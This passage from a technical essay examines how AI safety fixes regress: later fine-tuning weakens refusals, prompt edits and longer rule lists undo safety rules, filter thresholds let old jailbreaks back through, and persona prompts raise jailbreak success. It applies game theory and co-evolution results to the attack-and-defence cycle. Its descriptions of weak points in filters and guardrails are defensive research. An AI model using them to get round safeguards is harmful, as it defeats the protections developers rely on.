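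The safety text helped mainly when it came last. In one comparison, two copies of the model received the same safety text and web text in opposite orders. On one set of harmful requests, the refusal rate fell by 34.8 points in the copy that received the safety text last and by 50.7 points in the copy that received it first.

A developer who tests a new base only after its first safety training could therefore miss how easily later training will weaken its refusals. The size of this risk in large models is unclear. The protection fell from 9.1 points to about 0.5 as the extra text shrank from 1% to 0.0125% of earlier pretraining. Lu and colleagues measured refusals of harmful requests, not resistance to jailbreak templates. The safety copy also refused more harmless requests.

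### Weaknesses that a successor inherits

A correlation of 0.811 between pretraining runs is still high, so a successor may keep many of its predecessor's weaknesses. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) studied when a jailbreak that works on one model also works on another. They tested 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, ranging from 500 million to 70 billion parameters. They combined 33 jailbreak methods with 313 harmful requests to make 10,329 prompts, and gave each prompt to every model ten times.

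The researchers measured similarity with 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they found the 100 others with the closest activations in each model, then checked how much the two models' lists overlapped. Two models are similar by this measure if they group the same prompts together, even if their weights and activations are numerically very different.

They then tested how well an attack's average score on one model predicted whether at least one of ten attempts would succeed on another. Transfer was never weak between highly similar models, though attacks also transferred well between some dissimilar ones. Similarity and transfer were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

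Angell and colleagues also trained models to be more similar. In each of three pairs, they trained a student model on a teacher model's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, mixing in the student's own refusals to preserve its safety training. Similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42 in one pair. In all three, attacks that worked on the student became more likely to work on the teacher, although the student was never trained on the teacher's answers to harmful requests.

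Angell and colleagues conclude that the student inherits the teacher's weaknesses. If so, a developer who trains a successor on an older model's harmless answers could also pass on that model's weaknesses. But the experiment tested whether attacks developed on the student worked on the teacher, since an attacker could use the student as a stand-in for a closed model. It did not measure how many of the teacher's existing weaknesses the student acquired.

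When an old attack works on a new model, the cause may be a flaw inherited from the old model, a weakness of the new base model, or damage from a patch. Testing the old model can reveal an inherited flaw. To tell the other two causes apart, the developer would have to train the new base both with and without the patch and run the same attacks on each version. Comparisons of released models rarely allow this. For example, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5 had none of the ten universal jailbreaks for biology that testers found on Grok 4.3, but about as many or more in four other areas. Those counts alone cannot identify the cause.

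## How edits to system prompts and filters can lose earlier fixes

A developer can also lose a fix without changing the model's weights. A rule in the system prompt works only while it stays there and the model follows it, and a filter works only if it scores the attack above its blocking threshold. Routine edits, including those unrelated to safety, can undo either fix.

### Deleted and conflicting rules

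Some of a deployed model's good behaviour comes from its system prompt. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026), a study of unwanted habits that models learn from training data, tested Claude models with Anthropic's published system prompts for them. The prompts made the habits much less common but did not eliminate them. Deleting such a prompt would probably make the habits more common again, because the weights still produce them.

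Shortening a prompt carries a similar risk. A rule that works can look unnecessary because it leaves no visible failures, so it is hard to tell which sentences are safe to cut. The Claude experiment does not show which sentences mattered. The rules may have opposed the habits directly, or the extra text may have suppressed them in a more general way.

A new rule can also conflict with an old one. Suppose a developer blocks a prompt injection by adding a rule that an agent must ask the user before sending a file to a new address. Months later, a colleague adds a rule against interrupting users with questions. The old rule is still in the prompt, but the model may now follow the new one instead, because no code determines which takes priority. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (Mu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) points out that models learn only through training to put the system prompt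 above the user's messages, so even that priority can fail by accident or under attack.

### Crowded prompts

Each round of prompt hardening tends to add rules, and models follow long lists less reliably than short ones. Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) measured this decline in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* with a test called IFScale. They asked 20 models to write a business report that included between 10 and 500 specified words, then calculated the share of those words that appeared.

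Scores fell in three patterns as the list of words grew. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 stayed nearly perfect up to at least 150 words and then fell, and the best score at 500 words was 68%. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined steadily, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet scoring 52.7% at 500 words. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 4 Scout dropped steeply from the start, then levelled off at 7% to 15%. Around 150 to 200 words, models were also more likely to miss words late in the list, where a developer would naturally add the newest fix.

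Newer models do far better on this test. *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*, a repeat of IFScale by Arize, which sells AI monitoring tools, found that 2026 models included every word on a 500-word list. GPT-5.5 included 99% of the words on a 5,000-word list.

Including a word is an easy rule to follow, though. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) combined required and forbidden words with rules on the length, paragraph count, exact opening word, and exact closing sentence of a short essay. The table gives the percentage of essays that followed every rule.

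| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8 | 75.0 | 23.8 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9 | 82.5 | 31.2 | 1.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0 | 59.4 | 11.9 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5 | 45.0 | 10.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8 | 35.0 | 9.4 | 0.6 |

This is a much stricter measure than IFScale's, because one broken rule makes the whole essay fail. If each rule holds with probability p and failures are independent, all k rules hold with probability pᵏ. Forty rules that each hold 98% of the time, for example, would all hold in only 45% of answers. Vasileva found in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* that failures in text tasks were nearly independent.

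Multiplication explains only part of the fall. Claude Sonnet 5's score at ten rules implies that it followed each rule about 99.4% of the time. At that rate, about 60% of its essays should have been perfect with 80 rules, but none were, so it must have broken individual rules more often when the lists were longer. Part of the reason may be that a short essay has little room for dozens of required words.

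The important measure for a safety patch is how often the model still follows that particular rule after the developer adds others. In a programming example from *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), Gemini 1.5 Pro obeyed a limit on characters per line 99% of the time when it was the only style rule, but 20% of the time alongside five others. Claude 3.5 fell from 97% to 2%. Newer models may do better if the prompt is well organised. In *LIFT* (2026), adding rules elsewhere in a document had only a mild effect on frontier models when the number of rules per section stayed the same, while smaller models kept getting worse.

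These experiments tested harmless rules, mostly about style and format, without anyone trying to make the model break them. They make it plausible that a growing prompt weakens an old safety rule, but they don't measure how often that happens. Many prompts are also still fairly short. Mu and colleagues counted an average of 5.1 testable rules in prompts from two public collections, although some had many more.

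Reformatting the list can also affect how many rules a model follows. When Eliav presented 80 rules as a table instead of plain text, the share that Gemini 3.5 Flash followed fell by 15 percentage points. For the other four models, the share changed by 2.5 points or less.

### Old instructions that return through unused code

The text that reaches a model may differ from the prompt its developer last approved, because software assembles that text from several places. In July 2025, such a difference led Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, to post antisemitic messages, some of which praised Hitler. xAI paused the chatbot's replies.

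xAI said the trouble began at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, when an update to a code path upstream of the bot added "a set of deprecated instructions" (quoted in The Post Millennial). According to Wccftech, the update was active for 16 hours, and xAI said the cause was independent of the underlying language model. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that xAI then removed the old code, restructured the system and began publishing the new prompt.

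In this incident, Grok lost a behavioural safeguard rather than becoming vulnerable to an old jailbreak again. xAI's explanation does not involve an attack that it had previously patched, and some of the Nazi references appeared without any prompting, although Musk said that Grok had been too compliant with users' prompts. The same mechanism could still undo a patch if unused code holds a prompt from before a safety rule was added. Reactivating that code could remove the rule, and tests of the model alone would not detect the change.

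A prompt edit had already reached Grok's users without proper review in February 2025. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that an employee made an unapproved change that briefly stopped Grok from using results that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation.

### Updating a filter from a few examples

A developer who discovers a new jailbreak may have only one or two examples of it, too few to train a filter. To get more, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, had a language model write about 1,000 imitations of each attack that kept its style but changed the harmful request. They then trained an existing filter on the imitations and harmless chats.

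After researchers patched six kinds of jailbreak using one example of each, the average attack success rate fell by a factor of more than 240, and by a factor of more than 15 on altered forms of the same attacks. Because they patched all six together, the experiment can't show whether a second update would have weakened the first.

*AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing that. Its filter compares each prompt's internal representation with those of ordinary safe and unsafe prompts. If the prompt is unusually far from both groups, the filter treats it as a new kind of jailbreak and trains on it, changing only a small set of added weights. In one run, a single filter learned ten kinds of jailbreak in sequence and blocked every test prompt.

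Yang and colleagues conclude that the filter still blocks earlier attacks after later updates. But they tested it on each attack just after training it on that attack, so the perfect score doesn't show whether the tenth update weakened the defence against the first attack. They also repeatedly tested the filter on ordinary safe and unsafe prompts, and its performance barely changed, but those prompts were not jailbreaks.

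*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's method, which starts from a written list of permitted and forbidden content, called a constitution. A language model writes training examples for every category on the list, and other programs translate them, reword them and insert them into known jailbreaks. To cover a new threat, the developer edits the list and generates new data. The new data will also cover the old threats as long as their categories stay on the list.

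Sharma and colleagues first built a strict prototype that blocked many harmless requests, and paid outsiders to attack it. In more than 3,000 hours, nobody found a jailbreak that worked on all ten test questions. A later version raised the refusal rate on real traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and blocked over 95% of jailbreaks in an automated test. The two versions had different constitutions and faced different tests, so these results don't show whether the looser one let through any attacks that the prototype had stopped.

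### Moving the threshold

Most such filters give each request or answer a score and block those above a threshold. A developer who receives complaints about over-refusal can raise the threshold. Suppose a filter assigns scores between 0 and 1 to 100,000 harmless requests and 1,000 stored attacks.

| Threshold | Harmless requests blocked | Attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 400 | 960 |
| 0.80 | 100 | 900 |

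Raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.80 stops the filter from blocking 300 harmless requests, but it also lets through 60 attacks that the filter used to block, a negative flip rate of 60/960, or 6.3%. The change blocks no new attacks, because a higher threshold can't block anything that a lower one allowed.

Retraining can have a similar effect even if the developer never meant to loosen the filter. Suppose the developer now trains the filter on a new attack that hides requests in computer code. The filter starts giving higher scores to anything that contains code, and at a threshold of 0.80 it would block 250 harmless requests. To bring that number back to 100, the developer raises the threshold to 0.88. The filter now lets through an old role-play attack that it used to block, even though the attack scores 0.85 both before and after the retraining.

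Peng and colleagues recalibrated their filter in this way, choosing a threshold that kept the refusal rate unchanged. This allows a fair comparison between filters, but because the allowance for false alarms is fixed, catching more new attacks may mean missing more old ones.

A better filter can ease the trade-off. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes four generations of Anthropic's system. Between the first and the fourth, the refusal rate in real traffic fell from 0.073% to 0.050%, and the rate at which paid attackers found serious weaknesses fell from 0.0187 to 0.0051 per thousand attempts. The 0.0051 figure comes from one weakness found in about 198,000 attempts. At the first generation's rate, attackers would have found about four, so chance could explain some of the improvement.

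Cunningham and colleagues also reused stored attacks. They set the threshold of one first-stage filter so that it flagged the vast majority of past attacks, and they compared filter designs on about 7,000 stored exchanges from attackers whose work they had never used for training. This was a static re-test, but it produced only average success rates, not a count of negative flips.

### Fixes tested in only one configuration

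An edit to the system prompt can change how well a model resists jailbreaks even if it removes no safety rule. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (August 2026), Park, Kim and colleagues tested seven open models in six "operational states", their term for the condition that earlier context puts a model in. One state was the default, and the other five came from system prompts that gave the model a personality high in openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness or neuroticism.

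The researchers created jailbreaks against each model in its default state, using three attack methods and 50 harmful requests, then ran the same text in the other states. Against Llama 2 7B, the LAA method succeeded 2% of the time by default and 58% with the conscientious personality. But on Llama 3.1 8B, the success rate of another method, AutoDAN, fell from 54% to 2% when the prompt made the model agreeable. Without a jailbreak, the harmful requests failed in every state.

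At least one personality raised the success rate in 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack. The rise was ten percentage points or more in seven combinations, but many of the increases were small, and one request out of 50 accounts for two points. The largest result also depends on which requests are tested. On two other sets of requests, which the researchers scored with a cruder keyword check, LAA never succeeded against Llama 2 7B in any state.

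Ordinary job descriptions had large effects too. Park and colleagues ran LAA again with 15 role prompts from a public collection. On Llama 2 7B, all 15 raised the success rate, from 2% to between 10% and 86%. On Llama 2 13B, the rate was 14% by default, 64% for a philosophy tutor and 4% for a performance engineer. No personality was consistently safe or unsafe across models and attacks, so a developer can't just avoid the risky ones.

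Park and colleagues suggest reporting both an attack's default success rate and how much that rate varies between states. For a patch, the highest success rate in any state matters more than the variation. For example, Llama 3.1 8B scored poorly for stability under LAA, but only because some personalities lowered the attack's success rate below its 90% default.

The models are small and date from 2023 and 2024, and none had been patched against these attacks. Still, the study gives good reason not to assume that a fix tested under one system prompt will hold under another. A company that builds on the model with its own prompt, or a developer who rewrites the model's role, would need to repeat the test.

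Adding document search to a product can also weaken a filter that nobody has edited, because the filter's verdict can depend on the other text in the prompt. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) tested filters on requests with and without retrieved documents like those many products add to prompts. For filters that check requests, the documents changed the verdict in 3% to 24% of cases, depending on the filter, and on average 72% of those changes were from right to wrong.

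## Why attack and defence can go in circles, and how fictitious play helps

An old attack can come back even when every patch works as its developer intended. If each patch addresses only the newest attack and is weak against some other one, attackers and developers can repeat the same few moves forever. Game theorists have studied such cycles since the mid-twentieth century. One of their oldest remedies is to respond to all of the opponent's past moves, not just the latest.

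### A patching game that cycles

Suppose an attacker has three attacks and a developer has three defences, each built to stop one of the attacks. The table gives the success rate of each attack against each defence, in per cent.

| | D1 | D2 | D3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 5 | 40 | 80 |
| A2 | 80 | 5 | 40 |
| A3 | 40 | 80 | 5 |

Attack and defence form a zero-sum game, because the developer loses whatever the attacker gains. A best response is the strategy that does best against the opponent's current strategy.

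The attacker opens with A1, and the developer's best response is D1, which cuts A1's success rate to 5%. The attacker's best option against D1 is A2, which succeeds 80% of the time, so the developer moves to D2. A3 then succeeds 80% of the time, so the developer moves to D3. Now A1 works 80% of the time, so the developer goes back to D1 and the cycle begins again. A1's success rate rose from 5% under D1 to 40% under D2 and 80% under D3. This is a true regression, even though each patch worked against the attack it targeted.

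Suppose there is also an all-round defence, D*, that holds every attack to 10%. A developer who patches only the latest attack will never choose D*, because some specialist defence always holds that attack to 5%. A developer who considers the average over all attacks seen so far will choose D* after A1 and A2, when the averages are 42.5% for D1, 22.5% for D2, 60% for D3 and 10% for D*.

### Brown's rule and Robinson's theorem

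George Brown proposed this way of choosing in a RAND report in 1949 and published it in 1951 under the name fictitious play. Each side plays a best response to the average of everything the opponent has done. Let sᵢⱼ be the success rate of attack i against defence j, let xᵢ be the share of past rounds in which the attacker used attack i, and let yⱼ be the share in which the developer used defence j. Then

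next attack = the i with the largest Σⱼ sᵢⱼyⱼ

next defence = the j with the smallest Σᵢ xᵢsᵢⱼ

Berger (2007), in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play*, points out that Brown had the players take turns, whereas later authors have them move at the same time. Taking turns matches patching more closely, because a developer usually sees a new attack before responding to it.

Robinson (1951), in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, proved that the rule works for every finite zero-sum game between two players, with either order of moves. Such a game has a value v. By mixing their strategies in the best proportions, the attacker can guarantee an average success rate of at least v, and the developer can hold it to at most v. Robinson proved that the average success rate of the best attack against the developer's history approaches v, as does the average success rate of the attacker's history against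 the best defence. The value is 10% with D* available and 41.7% without it. In the second case, both sides have to use their three options equally often.

Her proof works by induction on the size of the table. If some attack or defence was never a best response during a long stretch of play, the players were in effect playing a smaller game without that option, and the theorem already holds for smaller games. If every option was a best response at some point, the options' running totals can't be far apart. In both cases the gap between the two players' totals grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the gap between their averages shrinks to zero.

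The theorem covers averages, so the choices in individual rounds can still look bad. Suppose the players take turns in the game with D*, starting from A1, and the developer chooses D* in a tie. The developer chooses D1 in round 1 and D* in rounds 2 to 7. The attacker plays A2 throughout, because every attack succeeds equally often against D*, so the single use of D1 still determines which attack has the best average. By round 8 the attacker has played A1 once and A2 seven times. Against that history, attacks would beat D2 an average of 9.4% of the time, slightly less often than D*, so the developer switches to D2, which A3 beats 80% of the time. The attacker then switches to A3 and the developer returns to D*. Both keep these choices until round 65, when the developer switches to D3.

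Over those 65 rounds the developer used D* 62 times. The best attack averages 11.5% against the developer's record and the best defence averages 9.9% against the attacker's record, so the theorem's two averages are nearly equal. But anyone who released the round 8 version to the public would have released D2 instead of D*.

### How fast the averages settle

Researchers measure progress by the duality gap, the difference between those two averages. It is zero only when the two records form an equilibrium, meaning neither side could do better by changing its mix.

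Robinson's argument gives a very weak guarantee on speed. With m attacks and n defences, the gap after t rounds shrinks at least as fast as t^(−1/(m+n−2)). For three attacks and four defences the exponent is −1/5, and cutting the gap by a factor of ten could take 100,000 times as many rounds. In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that the true rate was t^(−1/2) in every game. At that rate, the same reduction would take only 100 times as many rounds.

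The conjecture is false. *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (2014) gave a game with a far slower rate, but only if an adversary decides every tie between equally good moves. *Fast Convergence of Fictitious Play for Diagonal Payoff Matrices* (2019) showed that the same game reaches Karlin's rate under a fixed rule for ties, so a weaker form of the conjecture remained open. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, disproved that form too, with a game with ten actions per player in which no ties occur after the first move and the gap shrinks only as t^(−1/3).

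Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono went further in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (November 2026). For every whole number k ≥ 2, they construct a game, again without ties after the first move, in which the gap shrinks as t^(−1/k). At k = 8, the game has 76 actions per player, and shrinking the gap tenfold takes 100 million times as many rounds. They developed the games with help from ChatGPT and Gemini and checked the proof in Lean, a proof-checking language.

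These games are deliberately difficult, and a real contest between attacks and patches may be much easier. Still, a developer who patches by hand gets through perhaps dozens of rounds, and no general theorem guarantees much after so few. The practical case for training on history therefore rests more on examples like D*, where it helps immediately, than on its behaviour in the limit.

The theorem also requires the game to be zero-sum. In *Some Topics in Two-Person Games*, Lloyd Shapley gave examples of other games in which even the averages never settle. Patching isn't strictly zero-sum, since developers also care about over-refusal and attackers about effort. If over-refusal depends only on the choice of defence, it doesn't affect which attack is best, and if effort depends only on the choice of attack, it doesn't affect which defence is best. Play then runs exactly as it would in a zero-sum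 game with both penalties included in the payoffs. The averages may not settle when the two sides value the same success differently, for example if attackers chase easy, embarrassing outputs while the developer worries mainly about weapons.

### A deployed model is one strategy

In rock-paper-scissors, fictitious play never stops cycling. Wang writes out the sequence for one tie-breaking rule: one round of the first move, three of the second, five of the third, then seven of the first, and so on in longer and longer runs. After 900 rounds, the player has used the three moves 280, 300 and 320 times, close to a third each. The player then makes the first move 61 times in a row, so an opponent who looks only at the current move will win easily.

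Attackers face only the version that is live today. Robinson's guarantee concerns the average of all past versions, so it does not protect any single release. If D* did not exist, the developer's equilibrium strategy would be to use D1, D2 and D3 a third of the time each, and whichever one was live, some attack would succeed against it 80% of the time.

A company could actually mix models by sending each request to one of three at random. Every attack would then succeed 41.7% of the time. But a jailbreaker can usually try again, and with three independent tries would succeed at least once about 80% of the time. Mixing suits contests in which the attacker loses something by failing.

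A developer therefore needs a single defence whose worst result is tolerable. A cross-play table, which scores every version of the attacker against every version of the defender, makes such a defence easy to recognise. In the example, the worst result is 80% for each specialist and 10% for D*. A developer who chose the release by its worst result would not have released D2 in round 8. The weights (4, 0) in the earlier toy model, which refused both attacks, had the same role as D*.

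### Double oracle and policy-space response oracles

Fictitious play counts every past round equally, including long runs of the same attack, which is how D2 returned. *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (McMahan, Gordon and Blum, 2003) avoids this with an algorithm called double oracle. The paper plans routes for a robot past hidden sensors, a problem in which both sides have too many options to list. Each side instead keeps a short list of strategies, and the algorithm solves the small game between the two lists exactly. It then searches the full set of strategies for each side's best response to the other's equilibrium mix, adds those responses to the lists, and repeats until neither side has anything to add.

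In the patching game, the algorithm starts with A1 and D1. The attacker adds A2. The attacker's solution to the small game is now to always play A2, so the developer adds D2. With two options each, the attacker's best mix is 68% A1 and 32% A2, and D1 and D2 both average 28.9% against it. D* averages 10% against the same mix, so the developer adds it, while the attacker adds A3. From then on, the developer's solution is D* alone, although the algorithm may still add D3 before it stops.

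In the second step, A1 briefly had no weight, as it would under latest-only patching, but it stayed on the list. Solving the small game brought it back into the mix as soon as the developer had a defence that was weak against it.

McMahan and colleagues proved that the algorithm always ends at an equilibrium, though it may first have to add every strategy in the game, as it must in rock-paper-scissors. *Policy Space Response Oracles* (Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues, 2024) cites a later proof that the number of steps grows exponentially in some games with hidden information.

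*A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to games in which each strategy is a trained neural network. Its algorithm, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), uses reinforcement learning to find approximate best responses. It estimates the payoffs by playing the networks against each other and records them in a cross-play table. A rule called the meta-strategy solver sets how much weight each past opponent gets in the next round of training. Putting all the weight on the latest opponent reduces PSRO to the latest-only patching that cycles. Equal weights give fictitious play, and the equilibrium weights of the table give double oracle.

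Equilibrium weights can be zero for some old opponents, and a new network that never trains against those opponents may lose to them. Lanctot and colleagues therefore guarantee every stored opponent a minimum share of the training. Bighashdel and colleagues describe this as protection against overfitting to a table that is still incomplete.

Filling in the table also takes a lot of computation. With 20 versions on each side, it has 400 entries. Adding one version to each side creates 41 more, and each may take many attempts to estimate. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) identifies these test matches as the part of the method that uses the most computation.

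### Halls of fame

Researchers in evolutionary computing independently found the same cycling. In competitive co-evolution, two populations of programs or robots evolve against each other. The individuals that do best against the other population survive, and mutated copies of them form the next generation. *Adversarial Genetic Programming for Cyber Security* (2020) lists the ways this goes wrong, including cycling and "coevolutionary forgetting", in which a population loses the ability to beat a particular opponent as it evolves.

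*Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* (Simione and Nolfi, 2019) calls cycling the most common outcome of competitive co-evolution experiments. It credits Rosin and Belew (1997) with the standard remedy, the hall of fame, which stores the best individual of every generation and scores new individuals against the whole archive.

In the patching game, an archive that keeps one copy of each distinct attack does better than fictitious play. D* has the lowest average both against A1 and A2 and against all three attacks, so the developer never goes back to D2, no matter how often the attacker repeats A2.

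A hall of fame protects only against old opponents. Simione and Nolfi distinguish historical progress, against past opponents, from global progress, against all possible ones. In a 1998 experiment by Nolfi and Floreano with predator and prey robots, the robots that evolved against a full archive of past opponents kept improving against them, but were less effective overall than robots that evolved without an archive. One reason is that current opponents get less weight as the archive grows. According to *A review of landmark articles in the field of co-evolutionary computing* (2015), Nolfi and Floreano suspected that this gradually removes the pressure to deal with them. For example, if a defence is scored equally against 50 old attacks and one new one, the new attack counts for about 2% of the score.

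In Simione and Nolfi's own method, robots evolve against 10 opponents at a time, chosen to be unlike one another, and then face all 80. The algorithm discards any robot that improved against the 10 but got worse against the rest. With this filter, they report, the robots made long-term global progress. The equivalent for patching would be to train on some known attacks and reject any patch that does worse on the others.

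### Digital Red Queen

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the length of the history matters. It used a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to write and mutate programs for Core War, a 1984 game. Two or more programs, called warriors, share the memory of a simulated computer, and each tries to make the others crash. Since the game doesn't separate code from data, a warrior can overwrite its opponents' instructions.

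The baseline was a single round of evolution against a fixed target. The researchers evolved one specialist against each of 294 warriors written by people. Of these human warriors, 96.3% lost to or tied with at least one specialist, but the average specialist could beat or tie with only 27.9% of them. Like D1, D2 and D3, the specialists covered nearly everything as a group, even though each left large gaps.

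In the full method, each round evolves a new warrior against all its predecessors at once. The researchers ran it from 96 starting warriors and also tried shorter histories, in which a new warrior faces only its last K predecessors. They counted a cycle whenever one warrior beat a second, the second beat a third, and the third beat the first. Increasing K from 1 to 10, the full history, reduced the number of cycles by 77%.

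Every such circle contains something very like a regression, because the newest of the three warriors loses to an opponent that one of the older two beats. The 77% drop in circles is therefore fair evidence that training against past opponents reduces regressions, at least in this game, but it doesn't eliminate them, since 23% of the circles remain. Kumar and colleagues compare total counts over all runs and don't say how many of the circles involved a large loss of ability.

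The warriors also became more general over the rounds, as measured against 317 human-written warriors that the evolution had never used. This happened at every history length, even K = 1, so training against only the latest opponent can still produce more general warriors while it cycles.

All the warriors in the Core War experiment come from one lineage, and each both attacks and defends. The experiment therefore has no counterpart to a developer who must also keep a product useful, which is an important difference from patching.

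### A proposal for jailbreaks and guardrails

*Hardening Agentic Web Populations Through Multi-Criterion Competitive Co-Evolution* (Raj and Deb, November 2026) proposes applying these ideas to language models. One population would consist of jailbreak strategies, the other of guardrails such as system prompts, classifiers and refusal policies. A cross-play table would score every jailbreak against every guardrail, and the two populations would take turns evolving while the other stayed fixed. The method comes from work on attack and defence strategies in simulated wargames. The article is a position paper and contains no experiments, although other researchers have already run multi-round contests with language models.

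Raj and Deb want to keep several goals separate instead of adding them into one score. An attacker wants jailbreaks that succeed and are hard to detect, while a defender wants a guardrail that blocks attacks without refusing harmless requests. Each side would end up with a set of strategies that make different trade-offs between its goals, and a developer could choose among them.

They acknowledge several difficulties. With 100 strategies on each side, one generation needs 10,000 scored contests, each of which takes at least one call to a language model. Nobody knows whether taking turns still works with many independent populations. The process would also produce strong jailbreaks, so they recommend restricting access to the evolved attackers and publishing only how well the defences held.

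The proposal scores each guardrail against every jailbreak in the current population, which prevents overfitting to a single rival. But it keeps no archive of past attacks, so nothing stops the guardrails from losing their resistance to an attack once it has died out of that population. Adding such an archive, known as a hall of fame, would fix this but make the table larger.

### When no cycle arises

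Some games cannot cycle. The simplest case is a game in which one defence is at least as good as every other against every attack. If D* held each attack to 4% instead of 10%, even a developer who patched only the latest attack would choose D* and keep it. Cycles are also impossible if one attack is the strongest against every defence, because the attacker keeps using it and the developer, having chosen the best defence against it, has no reason to change.

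Berger gives a more general condition. An improvement step is a change of strategy by one side that improves its result against the other's current strategy. If no chain of improvement steps returns to its starting point, a best-response cycle cannot occur. Leaving aside games with exact ties, this holds precisely when we can assign each pairing of attack and defence a number that rises with every improvement step by either side. Economists call these ordinal potential games. Berger proves that fictitious play with alternating moves settles on one fixed pair of strategies in these games, so the choices themselves converge, not only their averages. This happens because every switch follows a chain of improvement steps, and in a finite game a chain that never loops has to end.

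The patching game fails this test because its improvement steps can loop from A1 through D1, A2, D2, A3 and D3 back to A1. Even if the table had a stable pair, the game could still fail, because the players could keep cycling among the other options without ever reaching that pair.

A developer can also rule out regressions by requiring each new defence to be at least as good as the last one against every known attack. Adding a separate filter and leaving the existing model, prompt and filters unchanged comes close to this, since the new filter can only block more. However, false alarms accumulate with each filter, and the guarantee ends if the developer later loosens an old filter or retrains the model.

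## What multi-round attack and defence experiments found

In experiments with real models, several research groups have trained attackers and defenders in turn for two to fifteen rounds. When they tested the last defender against the earliest attacks, it usually still resisted them. But most of the experiments with language models skipped that test or ran only part of it. The clearest individual regressions come from a 2019 study of a much simpler system.

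### How to read a cross-play table

A cross-play table has a row for each version of the defender and a column for each version of the attacker. The invented example below gives attack success rates in per cent. Attacker A0 learned to beat defender D0, the developer trained D1 on A0's attacks, A1 learned to beat D1, and so on.

| | A0 | A1 | A2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D0 | 90 | 92 | 94 |
| D1 | 5 | 85 | 88 |
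| D2 | 6 | 8 | 80 |
| D3 | 35 | 7 | 10 |

A regression appears as a rise in attack success down a column. A0 succeeds 5% of the time against D1, 6% against D2 and 35% against D3, so the defender lost much of its resistance to A0 in the last round of training. The usual summary figures would not show this, because each new defender does well against the attacks it has just trained on (5%, 8% and 10%), and the average success rate of the three attackers is 17% against D3, well below the 31% against D2.

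All the evidence about regressions is in the lower left, where newer defenders are tested against older attackers. The upper right, where newer attackers are tested against older defenders, shows whether the attacker can still beat those defenders.

With 200 attempts per cell, chance alone will often produce a gap of two points, so the rise from 5% to 6% is not evidence of a real change. Negative flips can also occur while the overall score stays the same. If A0 is a live model that writes new prompts for every test, the column measures resistance to that attacker's style, and nobody can count flips because the prompts don't match between tests.

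### Old attacks against the last defender

Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) published a full table of this kind in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*. They trained a classifier to detect offensive messages, then asked crowdworkers to write offensive messages that it would mark as safe. They then trained a new version on those messages and all the earlier data, and ran three rounds of this process. From the second round on, crowdworkers had to write messages that both the original classifier and the latest one marked as safe.

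The table gives each detector's F1 score, which combines the share of offensive messages it catches with the share of messages it flags that are actually offensive. Higher scores are better.

| Detector | Original test data | Round 1 messages | Round 2 messages | Round 3 messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| After round 1 | 81.3 | 71.8 | 0.0 | 32.1 |
| After round 2 | 78.9 | 79.0 | 64.4 | 0.0 |
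| After round 3 | 78.0 | 78.2 | 62.1 | 59.9 |

The zeros follow from the experiment's rules, which required workers to fool exactly those detectors. Workers wrote the round 3 messages to get past the round 2 detector and never tried them on the round 1 detector, which scored an F1 of 32.1 on them. The test set has about 100 offensive messages from each round, so that score is possible only if the round 1 detector caught at least 19 round 3 messages that the newer detector missed.

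Those are regressions by the definition used here, although nobody had patched those particular messages. The workers were searching for messages the newer detector missed, so the 19% is not a general rate.

The detector got only slightly worse on attacks it had trained on. The last round of training lowered F1 from 79.0 to 78.2 on the round 1 messages and from 64.4 to 62.1 on the round 2 messages, but two or three messages could account for these differences. The drop on the original data, from 83.3 to 78.0, is better evidence of a real loss because that test has almost 16,000 comments. F1 fell there even though every version trained on the original data again. Part of the drop may come from extra false alarms, which also lower F1.

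*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) describes nine rounds of attack and defence with KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than people do. Other researchers had found that an otherwise weak opponent could beat KataGo with a "cyclic" attack, in which KataGo forms a ring of stones and fails to recognise that the opponent is about to capture it. In each round, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo, the defender, further, with 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. They then trained the attacker against the new defender. Afterwards, they played every attacker against every defender.

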